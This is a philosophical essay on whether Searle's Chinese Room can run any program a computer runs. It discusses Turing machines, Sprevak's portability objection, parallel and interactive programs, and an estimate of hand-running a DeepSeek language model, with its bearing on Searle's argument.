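The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Otto, a patient whose failing neurons surgeons replace with artificial ones. Searle, in the Chinese Room, controls one of these artificial neurons. When Otto's other neurons stimulate it, a light goes on in the room. Searle follows his program and adjusts some valves and switches. A radio link then makes the artificial neuron release neurotransmitter, as the natural one would have done. Neither man knows about the arrangement, and the rest of Otto's nervous system works as before.

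Suppose that Otto understands his own language because his brain runs a program. If running a program requires that no link between a symbol and its effect pass through a person, his brain stopped running the program when Searle took over the first neuron. A functionalist who accepts this condition has to say that Otto then stopped understanding, even though billions of other neurons were working normally. The functionalist could avoid this by allowing a few links to pass through a person, but would need some reason for setting the limit at, say, ten percent.

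If an automatic relay replaced Searle and responded to the same signals with the same releases, nothing else in Otto's brain would be different. Since functionalists care only about causal roles, they have no obvious grounds for accepting the relay and rejecting Searle. They could exclude him with a rule that no part of a thinking system may itself think, but nobody would conclude that people had never understood English if scientists discovered that each neuron was dimly conscious, as in Cole's example.

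Searle can accept the operator as part of what runs the program at every stage and say that Otto's understanding gradually disappears as his brain loses its causal powers. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described this outcome in 1980, with computer chips in place of Searle. He wrote that you would keep speaking as you do now but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn intended this as an objection to Searle, and many readers will find the outcome hard to believe. A functionalist can press the objection only by holding that the replacements preserve everything that matters to the mind. If a person works the replacements, the functionalist must then also accept that person as part of what runs the program.

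## Checking whether the room can run every program

If a careful person can run a program by following its instructions, the room can run at least some programs. But Searle needs it to be able to run any program that a defender of strong AI might choose as C. In 1990 he wrote that one hardware system "can run an indefinite range of computer programs", but an indefinite range could still leave some programs out. The usual support for the claim that the room can run any program comes from Turing's 1936 work.

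### Turing's universal machine

The four-state machine that prints 0s and 1s forever is a simple Turing machine. Others have longer tables and react differently to different symbols, but in a single step each can at most read a square, write on it, move to the next one and change state.

*We should only look for the Computational Mind...* (Petters and Jung, 2024) explains that Turing arrived at this design by considering a person calculating by fixed rules and breaking the work down into reading a symbol, writing one, and shifting attention to the next square. The philosopher Paul Schweizer adds that the person must be able to follow the rules without knowing what the symbols mean. Searle designed the room so that its operator works this way.

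Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. The table of this universal machine never changes. Its tape holds a description of some other machine's table, a letter for that machine's current state, and a copy of that machine's tape with a marker on the scanned square. The first row of the 0-and-1 printer, for example, could appear as "a, blank: print 0, right, b". The universal machine then repeats four steps:

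1. Find the row for the current state and the marked symbol.
2. Write the symbol that the row gives on the copied tape.
3. Move the marker as the row says.
4. Replace the state letter with the new one.

An operator with a pencil and enough paper can do all of this, so he is himself a universal machine and can follow the table of any Turing machine he is given. This is a good reason to take seriously Searle's offer to run any formal program his critics like.

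### What the Church-Turing thesis guarantees

The Church-Turing thesis concerns "effective" methods, which a person could carry out by following a finite number of exact instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a common wording is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. Nobody can prove this, because it connects a mathematical definition with an informal idea of what people can calculate, but the evidence for it is very strong. Logicians in the 1930s and 1940s proposed several different definitions of a computable function, which all picked out the same functions. Petters and Jung mention that a machine with just two counters, which it can raise, lower and check for zero, can compute everything a Turing machine can.

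All these results are about functions. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that Turing showed how to convert a method in Church's formalism into a method for a Turing machine, and that the two methods are still different even though they give the same outputs for the same inputs.

If C works out its replies by an effective method, the Church-Turing thesis implies that some Turing machine gives the same replies, and the operator can run that machine. But the thesis doesn't imply that the machine goes through the same steps as C. Strong AI is a claim about programs, not just about answers, so Searle can't get the matching premise from the thesis alone.

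Church and Turing's thesis is about what a person can calculate by rule. A second misunderstanding, which makes the thesis sound even stronger, is that Turing set a limit on what any machine could compute. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, calls this a myth and says it is widespread in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Neither Turing nor Church said it, and a machine might conceivably have a basic operation that no person could carry out. In 1939 Turing described machines with an "oracle", which answers in one step questions that no Turing machine can settle in every case, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Searle's operator could not run a program that consulted an oracle.

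This gap probably doesn't help strong AI much. Nobody knows how to build an oracle, and *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* notes that people who explain the mind by computations in the brain typically think a Turing machine could compute the same things. It would be worse for Searle if the room couldn't run some ordinary programs.

### Sprevak's objection

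Sprevak (2007), in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*, argues that this is the case. He says that Searle takes the Church-Turing thesis to show that the room can run any program, that the thesis shows no such thing, and that the room in fact can't. "Portability" is the programmer's word for how easily a program moves from one kind of machine to another. The argument depends on a machine's functional architecture, meaning the basic operations, memory and control that it offers to programs. It goes roughly like this:

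1. A program is a way of combining basic operations, so what it can be depends on the functional architecture of the machine it runs on.
2. Machines with different architectures offer different basic operations, so a program for one may not run on another.
3. The room has one particular architecture, in which a man reads, compares and writes symbols one at a time.
4. For a program that needs another architecture, the Church-Turing thesis guarantees only that the room can compute the same function, perhaps by other steps.
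5. Therefore there are programs that the room can't run.

A tally machine with two counters, A and B, can only add one to a counter, take one away, or check whether a counter is at zero. Its addition program stops if B is zero, and otherwise takes one from B, adds one to A and starts again. Given 8 and 3, it passes through 9 and 2, then 10 and 1, and stops at 11 and 0. An operator with a table of digit sums looks up 8 and 3 and writes 11. He has computed the same function, but he hasn't run the tally program, because his paper never showed 9 and 2.

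Most of Searle's critics say that something in the room might understand Chinese. Filipović (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, calls Sprevak's criticism atypical because Sprevak agrees with Searle that nothing in the room does. He can agree because strong AI requires only that at least one program be enough for understanding. If that program is among those the room can't run, the room's failure to understand is no evidence against strong AI. Sprevak claims only that someone can accept everything Searle says about the room and still believe that understanding consists in running a program, not that he has shown this belief to be true. This position is attractive to anyone who finds it absurd that a man and some paper could understand Chinese.

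### Emulating another machine

Searle can reply that the operator can emulate the tally machine, which means imitating each of its operations with operations of his own. Suppose he writes "A: 8" and "B: 3" on a sheet and has the tally program on a card. Following his rule book, he reads the next line of the card and applies it to the numbers on the sheet. To add one to a counter, he raises the last digit by one or, if it is a 9, changes it to 0 and carries. When A goes from 9 to 10, he has to change one digit and write another, so a single step of the tally machine takes him several steps.

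The man in the room is running both the emulator and the tally program, at different levels of detail. He is running the emulator in the sense that the rule book determines every pencil stroke and treats the card as data. But if we look at the sheet only when he has finished a line of the card, it shows the tally machine's states in the right order, including 9 and 2. It would have done the same for any other starting numbers, and A and B have separate places on the sheet. This meets the conditions for a genuine mapping, including the counterfactual condition, so he is also running the tally program. People already say that a laptop is running an old console game when it runs the game through an emulator.

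Searle would therefore do better to rely on the universal machine than on the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis implies only that some Turing machine gives the same answers, whereas the universal machine goes through the states of the machine it simulates, one after another. If some Turing machine can run C, the operator can go through C's states too.

A defender of Sprevak could answer that the emulated program is a different one, because adding 1 is a basic operation for the tally machine but not for the operator. On this view, a program's basic operations are part of what makes it that program, so only a machine with those operations built in can run it. This is a possible but very strict standard for when two programs are the same. It would mean that two laptops with different processors could never run the same word processor, since each breaks the work into its own basic operations.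 It is also hard to see why understanding should depend on whether adding 1 takes one step or four.

Filipović argues that Sprevak must either give up part of his response to Searle or accept one of the standard replies, which would make his response depend on someone else's. The emulator might force this choice on him. If emulating C counts as running it, the room can run C, and Sprevak has to withdraw his claim that it can't. If he still wants to say that running C is enough for understanding, he has to find the understanding somewhere in the room, as supporters of the systems reply do. They may be right, but his own objection would then add nothing to theirs. He can avoid the choice only by denying that emulation counts as running a program, and then most of the software people use every day fails his standard.

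Another, simpler reply to the third step of Sprevak's argument is that Searle can refurnish the room for each program, since he doesn't need the same system to run them all. For the tally machine, he could give the operator two bowls of pebbles, with instructions to add a pebble, remove one, or check whether a bowl is empty. The operator would then be running the tally program directly, without an emulator. To save his conclusion, Sprevak needs a program whose architecture can't be built in the room, however it is furnished.

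### Interruptions, watches and dice

In *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis* (2018), the computer scientists Dean Petters and Achim Jung compare Searle's story with the batch jobs of early computers. Someone handed in the program and all the data at the start, the machine ran without interruption, and a printout came out at the end. The Church-Turing thesis covers only this pattern, in which a machine turns one fixed string of symbols into another. Modern programs receive input while they run, often at unpredictable times, so Searle can't use the thesis to extend his conclusion to them.

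Petters and Jung's 2024 paper lists seven ways programs go beyond the batch pattern, none of which lets a machine compute new functions of the batch kind. They compare the thesis to a rule that clay, concrete and stone bricks are interchangeable, which does not extend to houses because houses also have windows and pipes.

They are right about what the thesis covers. But the room may be able to run a program even if the thesis doesn't cover it. For most of the features they mention, Searle could add something to the room.

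| What the program needs | What Searle could add | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | A bell, and slips for marking the operator's place | A fast enough response |
| Memory of earlier exchanges | A notebook | Nothing, while the paper lasts |
| A real-time clock | A watch | The speed to meet deadlines |
| True randomness | Dice | Probably nothing |
| Running forever | Operators working in shifts | One person who has done it all |
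| Inspection of its own rules | Page numbers that the rules can refer to | Nothing |
| Many parts working at once | More operators | One person to ask |

Suppose someone outside the room asks about a brother's illness and then, while the operator is still working on a reply, pushes in another slip saying the brother has recovered. In the batch version, the operator wouldn't look at the second slip until he had finished the first reply. With a bell, he can write down the line he has reached and the values he is using, turn to the instructions for interruptions, and return to his place afterwards. Processors handle interruptions in much the same way.

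Dice give the operator numbers that are random enough for most purposes. A Turing machine can produce only pseudorandom numbers, which look random but follow from a rule. Petters and Jung point out that attackers have broken into real systems by exploiting the difference. If dice aren't random enough, the operator could use a Geiger counter. Running forever doesn't by itself take a program beyond Turing machines, since Turing's own machine for printing 0s and 1s never halts. The batch pattern does leave out programs that run forever and keep receiving input.

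Even a program that examines its own instructions needs very little equipment. In the programming language Lisp, a procedure can respond differently depending on whether the programmer wrote 7 or 3 + 4, whereas a Java procedure that receives a number gets 7 either way. The operator can do what the Lisp procedure does by looking at which of the two is on the slip and following a different rule for each.

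Programs with deadlines are harder for the room to run. The operator can recognize a double-click if someone stamps the time of each click on a slip. But timestamps won't make him work any faster, and an instruction to brake a car is useless if it arrives the next day. Slowness matters less in a written conversation, since people can converse by letter with weeks between replies.

Searle can therefore answer most of these cases, but he has to take them one at a time, as Petters and Jung say he should. He now has a reasonable generalization, that cheap equipment has been enough for nearly every feature anyone has suggested, but no longer a theorem that covers every program.

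The two computer scientists go further and suggest that meaning could arise in programs of this kind. They agree with Searle that a batch program contains no meaning. But they think an operator who took notes on a long exchange might come to understand it, even if his script told him how to take the notes. They also imagine rules that make him study his own rule book, for instance by recording which rules occur together or which usually come shortly before the end of a task.

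If the operator worked out some Chinese from his notes, the credit would go to his human intelligence and not to the program, as it would in the memorized room. Studying the rule book would teach him something about the book, perhaps that rule 12 usually comes before rule 40, but not which symbol meant "hamburger". Petters and Jung say he might then connect such patterns with the outside world, with help from people there. Much of his progress would then depend on that help, and Searle would say, as he did about the robot, that the help reaches the operator only as more symbols.

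### One operator or many

Some programs have parts that change at the same time. In the counter's two-cell circuit, a squiggle gives the left cell the right cell's old value and sets the right cell high only if both were low. An operator using two coins has to turn one first. Suppose the left coin shows heads and the right one tails, which stands for 2. When a squiggle arrives, he turns the left coin to tails to match the right. If he then looks at the coins to decide what to do with the right one, he sees two tails and turns it to heads. The coins now stand for 1, but the counter should have gone from 2 to 0.

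He can avoid the mistake by writing down both old values before touching either coin. The coins will then be right every time he finishes with a slip, so by the standard for mappings he is running the two-cell program, with extra steps in between. The same method works for a million cells, though it takes much longer. Programmers use it when they run brain-like networks on ordinary serial computers, which carry out one operation at a time.

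The method works less well if the parts run at their own speeds, with no shared moment at which to check them all. One man could roll dice to decide which part changes next, which would produce a possible order of events, but he couldn't make two things happen at the same instant. Computer scientists have several formal theories of such systems, and Petters and Jung say there is no counterpart to the Church-Turing thesis from which we could tell whether these theories are equally powerful. So Searle has no general result to rely on here, but a critic would still have to find a conversation program in which exact simultaneity made a difference.

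Searle also dealt with parallel programs by adding more people. In 1990 he imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of the units and connections in a network like those the Churchlands favored. With the right adjustments, the gym would answer Chinese questions correctly. Searle said that nobody in it would know a word of Chinese, and that the system as a whole would have no way to learn what any Chinese word meant.

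Others had already imagined crowds like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbors for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978 Block imagined the whole population of China phoning one another in the same pattern as neurons firing in a brain, and asked whether the nation could be in pain.

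In his paper on the gym, Copeland suggests that each player might stand for a unit that is either on or off. A player whose unit is on passes tokens to others, and the number of tokens stands for the strength of the connection. Green tokens push the receiver towards switching on, and red ones push against it. For instance, players B, C and D might pass player A one, two and three green tokens, and A might switch on if he gets at least four. If only B and D are on, A gets four tokens and switches on, but if only B and C are on, he gets three and stays off. To train the network, someone shouts out changes to the players' lists of how many tokens to pass and to whom.

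Copeland finds two bad inferences in Searle's use of the gym. The first is that since no player understands Chinese, the gym as a whole doesn't either. Copeland found the same mistake in the original room, but it is even plainer here because each player does only a tiny part of the work. The second is that since the gym doesn't understand Chinese, the network it simulates doesn't either. Searle himself has often warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated network might likewise lack understanding that the real one has.

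The second objection also applies to Searle's claim that one man is "computationally equivalent" to a parallel network. Copeland takes this to mean that a serial machine with unlimited time and memory can simulate any such network. If that is all it means, the man's failure to understand doesn't show whether the network understands. Copeland doesn't raise this objection against the original room, because he thinks the room actually manipulates symbols rather than just simulating something that does. He denies that networks generally manipulate symbols.

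Copeland allows one exception. An exact simulation of a computation is that computation, so if an exact simulation of a network failed to understand Chinese, the network would fail too. He sees no reason to think that the gym contains an exact simulation. A network that could converse might have as many as a quadrillion connections. If each player handled a thousand of them, the gym would need a trillion players, more than a hundred times the number of people alive.

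The gym seems exact enough for a small network. Player A does everything that his unit does, and the tokens cause him to switch on or off. The gym's size is a practical matter, and Searle could say that strong AI is a claim about every possible system, including impossibly large ones. Copeland answers that we would then be judging a world very unlike ours. We feel sure that a gym full of men passing tokens understands nothing because we picture an ordinary gym, and that picture is little help in judging a trillion people moving tokens without mistakes.

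In the gym, Searle also loses his best evidence, which was the single operator's report of what it was like to carry out the whole program. Each player can describe only his own tokens, so Searle can't have both a room that truly works in parallel and a person who has done all the steps in the same case.

### Does the architecture matter to strong AI?

Searle can fairly reject complaints about the room's architecture, because his opponents themselves hold that the machine doesn't matter. He says the basic premise of strong AI is that "the physical features of the implementing medium ...". Someone who accepts this premise and then objects that a man with a pencil is the wrong kind of machine is defending a different thesis.

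This defense is strong against anyone who appeals to silicon or wires, but weaker against Sprevak, because a functional architecture isn't a material. An engineer could build the tally machine from pebbles, beer cans or transistors, so a defender of strong AI could ignore the material and still require the counters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* makes a similar point about requirements on timing and parallelism. Theorists usually define an algorithm purely by its changes of state, so these requirements strictly conflict with the view that computation determines consciousness, though they arguably fit its spirit.

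So a defender of strong AI can appeal to architecture without contradiction, but she would have to say which architecture understanding requires and why emulating it isn't enough. Her answer also must not rule out every serial computer along with the man in the room. Requiring the program's parts to actually work at the same time would rule out both.

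## Checking size and speed with a language model run by hand

Searle's original target was a program that used restaurant scripts written by its programmers. The programs that now converse in Chinese are large language models, neural networks that have learned from enormous amounts of text. Computers run them with ordinary arithmetic, and some developers publish every number the computer uses, so the operator could in principle run one with pencil and paper. Damper complained that Searle never specified the program in the room, but anyone can now specify one. People also make the claim Searle wanted to refute, or one close to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2024 that language models had learned to understand human language.

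### What the book would contain

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Like other language models, they work on tokens, which are words, characters or pieces of words, and produce one token at a time. For the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the operator's book would contain a numbered list of about 128,000 tokens, 1.6 trillion stored numbers, and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. In simplified form, he would take each token of a question through these steps:

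1. Find the token in the list and copy out the 7,168 numbers that go with it.
2. Combine these numbers with results saved from earlier tokens, by multiplying and adding. Engineers call this step attention.
3. Score 384 blocks of stored numbers, called experts, and pick the six with the highest scores. Multiply and add through those six and one further block that he always uses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new stored numbers until he has been through 61 layers.

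After processing the question's last token, he calculates a score for every token in the list, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw the first token of his answer at random. He processes that token in the same way to draw the next one, and repeats this until he draws a token that marks the end.

No rule in the book describes how a Chinese word is used. The closest thing to a rule about a particular word is in the first three layers, where a fixed formula uses the token's number in the list to pick the experts. The formula determines which pages the operator opens, but it contains no information about what the word refers to.

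*Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) contrasts the room's explicit rules with a network's learned weights, the numbers it stores. This contrast makes little difference to whether the room and the computer run the same program, because a computer running a network also follows explicit instructions to multiply and add, using the weights as data, and the room's operator would do the same.

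It might still matter where the numbers came from. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, object that Searle can't assume that rules are insufficient for understanding without saying where the rules come from. They imagine a book that records a complete simulation of someone who knows both English and Chinese. In their view, the man who works through it, however slowly, is only "an implementation detail". DeepSeek's numbers came from training on 33 trillion tokens, so they depend on how people have used Chinese words. That may help give the symbols meaning, but it doesn't distinguish the room from the computer, since both use the same numbers.

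### Three thousand years for one token

DeepSeek (2026) states in its model card that 49 billion of the larger model's 1.6 trillion numbers are active for each token. The operator multiplies each active number by something and adds the product to a running total, which makes about two operations per number and roughly 98 billion per token. At one operation a second, without sleep, the operator would need about 3,100 years to produce one token. Nearly 60 of those years would be spent scoring all 128,000 possible next tokens at the end.

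The same arithmetic works for DeepSeek's smaller model and for Mistral Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion numbers, 52 billion of them active (Mistral 2026). The page counts assume 5,000 numbers to a page.

| Model | Active numbers per token | Time per token | Stored numbers | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 820 years | 284 billion | 57 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 3,100 years | 1.6 trillion | 320 million |
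| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 3,300 years | 1.05 trillion | 210 million |

For DeepSeek, 5,000 numbers to a page is reasonable because most of its numbers belong to the experts, which use a four-bit format with at most 16 possible values, so a printer could use a single letter for each. Printed on both sides of thin paper, at ten sheets to the millimeter, the larger book would make a stack 16 kilometers high. The count also depends on the version. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the card for the August 2026 release lists 1.7 trillion numbers, which would add 20 million pages.

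These times are too short. They leave out most of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the conversation, as does the pile of saved results. They include no time for finding the right page, and they allow only a second to multiply two numbers by hand. They also cover only one token. A question of 20 tokens and an answer of 100 would take about 370,000 years, and DeepSeek's models can write out long reasoning before they answer, which would add to the time.

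The operator would also make mistakes. If he got one step in 10,000 wrong, he would still make about 3,000 errors per token even if he did each step three times and kept the majority result. Doing each step seven times would reduce the chance of any error in a token to about one in 3,000, if his errors are independent, but each token would then take him 22,000 years.

Someone who worked without a break for fifty years would complete less than two percent of the calculations for one token. The operators would have to work in succession, each taking over the papers from the last. They would still be running the same program as the computer, because the program's state is on the paper. But no single person would have done all the steps for even one token, so Searle could no longer point to someone who has done every step and still understands nothing. He could imagine an operator who lives for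 a million years and never tires, but we would have to guess what such a person would report, and nobody has any experience of memorizing a trillion numbers.

### Rounding, dice and delay

The hand-run model would differ from the computer in many details, and the mapping between them can ignore only some of these.

Because of rounding, the order in which the operator adds numbers can change the result. Suppose he keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If he starts with 100, he gets 100.4, which he rounds to 100, and the second 0.4 disappears the same way. If he adds the two small numbers first, he gets 0.8, then 100.8, which he rounds to 101. Computers have the same problem. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that with a standard software library, the exact numbers computed for a token can depend on its position in the batch that the machine processes together. DeepSeek's engineers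 wrote replacements that give results identical to the last bit wherever the token is in the batch.

If the mapping required identical digits, a computer with the standard library could fail to match itself from one run to the next. It therefore seems reasonable to treat such small differences like the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 volts in a memory cell. But a tiny change can decide which expert comes sixth and which comes seventh, and that may change the answer. If someone counts the exact digits as part of the program, Searle can add instructions for rounding and the order of addition to the book. DeepSeek's engineers have shown that both can be held constant.

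Random draws are easier. If the probabilities for three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the operator and the computer will often choose differently, but so will two runs of the same computer. The match requires the same probabilities, not the same choices. We can check this by treating the random number as another input, r. In the notation used for the counter, the condition becomes

*f(next(p, i, r)) = δ(f(p), f(i), r)*.

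For example, if r is 0.6, both should pick the second token, because the first covers numbers up to 0.5 and the second covers 0.5 to 0.8. An operator with loaded dice would fail, because his draws would no longer follow the program's probabilities.

The mapping can also ignore elapsed time for this program, though it couldn't for one that has to brake a car. The next token depends on the text so far, the stored numbers and the random draw, but not on how long the previous step took. The delay would show in the conversation only if someone mentioned it.

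Changing the steps, however, would change the program. If the operator skipped half of the layers to save about a thousand years, or used only the two best experts, he would be running a different program even if most of his answers stayed the same. The parts must also affect one another in the same way. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes a language model as a machine with separate tapes for the history of tokens, for work in progress and for the text that users see. When the model writes out its reasoning before an answer, later steps use the token history and never read the displayed text. In the room, the tapes could be three trays. Altering a slip in the history tray should change the operator's next probabilities exactly as it would change the computer's, while smudging the copy meant for the people outside should not affect them. *Understanding LLM Failures* suggests similar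 tests for real models, such as replacing their reasoning with a slightly corrupted version or with irrelevant text of the same length.

### Is speed part of thinking?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his view, a creature that can't work out what is changing around it in time to fend for itself isn't practically intelligent, however complex it is. A fast computer might therefore be intelligent while a man who runs the same program by hand is not. If someone asked the hand-run model how to put out a kitchen fire, the answer would come too late to help.

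Dennett could even fit this speed requirement into strong AI, which Searle defined in terms of the right program with the right inputs and outputs. An answer that arrives 370,000 years late is arguably not the right output. This argument is persuasive for a program that controls a body but less so for conversation, because Dennett's standard of speed depends on the surroundings. If the people outside lived for billions of years and were in no hurry, the same operator with the same book would be quick enough. It is hard to believe that their patience determines whether anything in the room understands the word "hamburger".

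Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, took the opposite view in 1989. He concluded that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. According to the encyclopedia, meeting extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages. The gap here is far larger, since the operator is about three trillion times slower than a computer that produces thirty tokens a second. But nobody has said at what slowdown between a thousand and three trillion times understanding would stop, and it isn't clear what could settle the question.

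More people could also reduce the delay. If everyone alive took an equal share of the 98 billion operations and nobody had to wait for anyone else, a token would take about 12 seconds. I doubt many people who think the slow room doesn't understand would change their minds about the faster one.

### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, report that Searle considers speed "strictly irrelevant", since a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. They answer with a parallel argument about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagine a critic who replies as follows:

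1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not enough for luminance.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

The critic supports the third step by describing a man who pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this should produce electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch-black.

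The critic is wrong because the magnet moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. Maxwell could insist that the room is full of light too weak for human eyes, but the Churchlands expect that people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. They think the experiment shows nothing about the nature of light and that only further research could have settled the matter, and they say the same about Searle's room.

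According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker applied the example to speed in 1997. Pinker thinks Searle has slowed computation until we no longer recognize it as understanding, just as we don't recognize waves as light when they are slow enough.

Dennett and Pinker both object that the room is slow, but their claims differ. Dennett counts speed among the things that have to match, so the room isn't a match for a fast computer. If he is right, we may be correct that the slow room lacks intelligence, but this tells us little about the fast computer. Pinker argues that the room may match and that we misjudge it. If he is right and the program is enough, the slow room understands too and we have failed to notice. A critic therefore can't simply combine the two objections. The magnet could illustrate either view, depending on whether "light" includes waves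 that nobody can see.

Searle gave a good reply to the analogy in the same issue of the magazine, where he contrasted symbols with electromagnetic radiation, which has physical, causal properties. A physicist can say that waving the magnet faster would produce shorter waves, which affect the eye. A defender of strong AI can't say that running the program faster adds anything of this kind, because it is the same program at any speed, so she has to hold that the slow room already understands. The luminous room shows that we could be wrong to deny that the slow room understands, but it doesn't give us a reason to think it does.

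For a language model, Pinker's complaint still seems stronger than Dennett's, because nothing in the program depends on time. The program's size also supports Pinker's complaint, since a reader who imagines a man with a rule book probably pictures one volume and an afternoon's work, which is a poor guide to 320 million pages.

Slowness can't be the only reason people doubt that a language model run by hand understands language. People now talk to fast language models every day, so if speed were the main obstacle, most doubters should have changed their minds. Yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" on whether the models understand language. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) replaces the man in the room with an unlimited processor, observes that the room is then essentially a computer, and still concludes that manipulating symbols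 never leads to understanding. Neither paper shows that the doubters are right.

### Recent arguments that use the room

Some recent arguments against language models don't depend on whether the room runs the same program as a computer. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats Harnad's comparison with someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. It also cites the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, however large it becomes. This argument is about what the system had to learn from, so it would apply to the computer directly, whether or not a person could carry out the computer's steps.

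Bishop and Nasuto defend Searle's distinction between simulating something and instantiating it. That distinction may separate a language model from a human speaker, if the model simulates a speaker at all, but it doesn't separate the room from the model, because the operator who multiplies and adds DeepSeek's numbers is doing the model's calculation.

Other authors ask what kind of book the room contains, which matters more to whether the room runs the same program as a computer. Like Levesque, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that a finite book must contain methods for working out replies, since a questioner can ask for the sum of any two numbers. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) allows that Searle's room could contain either stored responses or a compact procedure. Although DeepSeek's book is not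 compact by ordinary standards, it is closer to a procedure because it uses the same stored numbers for every conversation.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) describes a chain of substitutes for a language model. A wide enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate the model's answers as closely as one likes, and a lookup table can reproduce the network's answers. The paper assumes that the table isn't conscious. Any theory on which the language model is conscious must then identify a difference between the model and either the table or the simpler network.

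The hand-run room does not belong in this chain because it keeps the 61 layers, the choice of experts and the saved results, all of which the table lacks. Someone who thinks these features matter would have to accept that the room has them too. The paper itself proposes continual learning as the missing feature, since a deployed model's stored numbers stay fixed while it answers. The operator never changes a number in his book either, so the room and the language model both lack the ability of a human speaker to learn as she talks.

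## Working out what a failed match does to the argument

Searle offers the case of the operator as evidence that he could run C, the program for conversing in Chinese, without understanding Chinese. If the room doesn't run C, the operator's ignorance is no evidence about C, though Premise 2 could still be true. Suppose none of the patients in a drug trial recovers, and the hospital then discovers that it gave them all the wrong pills. The trial no longer counts against the drug, but it doesn't show that the drug works either. Similarly, a critic who shows that the room doesn't run C has removed one reason to deny that computers understand, but hasn't shown that any computer does.

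### From no match to a full match

The match may also fail only in part, and then the damage to Searle depends on which part.

| What we find about the room | Support for premise 2 | What a defender of strong AI can still say |
|---|---|---|
| It runs none of the proposed programs | None | Any of them might be enough for understanding |
| It runs some of them | Only for the programs it runs | One of the others might be enough |
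| It gives C's answers by different steps | None | C's own steps might produce understanding |
| It runs C and could run any other program | Good, if the operator's ignorance is evidence about the whole room | The room understands, although the operator doesn't |

If the room can run only some programs, a defender of strong AI can use Sprevak's objection, but she has to assume that understanding comes from a program the room can't run. If the room can't run it because it needs two events to happen at exactly the same instant, she has to believe that understanding depends on that peculiar requirement. She also can't use the objection to defend today's language models, which need only arithmetic that people could do by hand, given enough time.

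If the room gives the same answers as C by different steps, it is evidence only against behaviorism and the Turing test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its conversation from a person's. Harnad thinks Searle made too much of this, because everyone already knew the test could give the wrong result.

### The price for the critic

Anyone who denies the match has to say what the room lacks. Suppose the computer keeps a list of everyone mentioned in the conversation, updates it after each sentence, and uses it to work out who "she" is. If the operator's book has no rules for this list, the room isn't running the computer's program. But once the critic points this out, Searle can add the rules and a sheet of paper for the list, then ask the operator again whether he understands Chinese.

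If the critic says instead that the room lacks silicon, she has conceded Searle's conclusion, because no program contains silicon.

Harnad says that anyone who calls the computer the "right" kind of implementation and the operator the "wrong" kind has given up implementation-independence, the principle that it makes no difference which physical system runs a program. He also rejects the objection that the operator is too slow or clumsy, because he doesn't think that is a problem in principle.

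Harnad's charge is fair against a critic who requires silicon, but a critic can also say that the room doesn't implement C. Implementation-independence means that the differences among things that run C don't matter, but it leaves open which things run C. Chalmers excluded rocks by requiring that a system would also have responded correctly to other inputs. He was explaining what it is to run a program, not adding an ingredient like silicon.

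A critic could abuse this freedom by inventing a condition just to exclude the operator. To check for this, we can ask whether anyone would have wanted the condition if Searle had never thought of the room, and whether ordinary computers satisfy it. The requirement about other inputs does well on both counts, but a careful operator satisfies it too. Fodor's condition, that nothing may come between a symbol and its effect, is hard to state so that it excludes the operator but still allows interpreted programs. A rule that no person may take part would allow every computer, but it seems designed only to exclude cases like Searle's.

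### Was the architecture always part of the claim?

Some critics may accept that the program alone isn't enough, but say it is enough when run on a machine with a suitable functional architecture. Searle has some evidence that this is a retreat. He quotes a common summary of strong AI, "The mind is to the brain as the program is to the ..." Harnad recalls that this comparison once seemed to help with the old problem of how mental states could be physical states. Mental states were said to be software, so nobody should look for them in the hardware. Anyone who said this and now insists on a particular kind of machine has given up part of that view.

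But many of Searle's opponents never made that claim. Functionalists had reason to care about the workings of the machine, since they define mental states by their causal roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dennett's 1987 view that programming "is precisely what could give something a mind", because it reorganizes how an object's changes of state depend on one another. Yet Dennett also thought it empirically unlikely that the right programs could run on anything except organic human brains. Harnad, who mostly defends Searle, admits that nobody was quite ready to call strong AI their own position.

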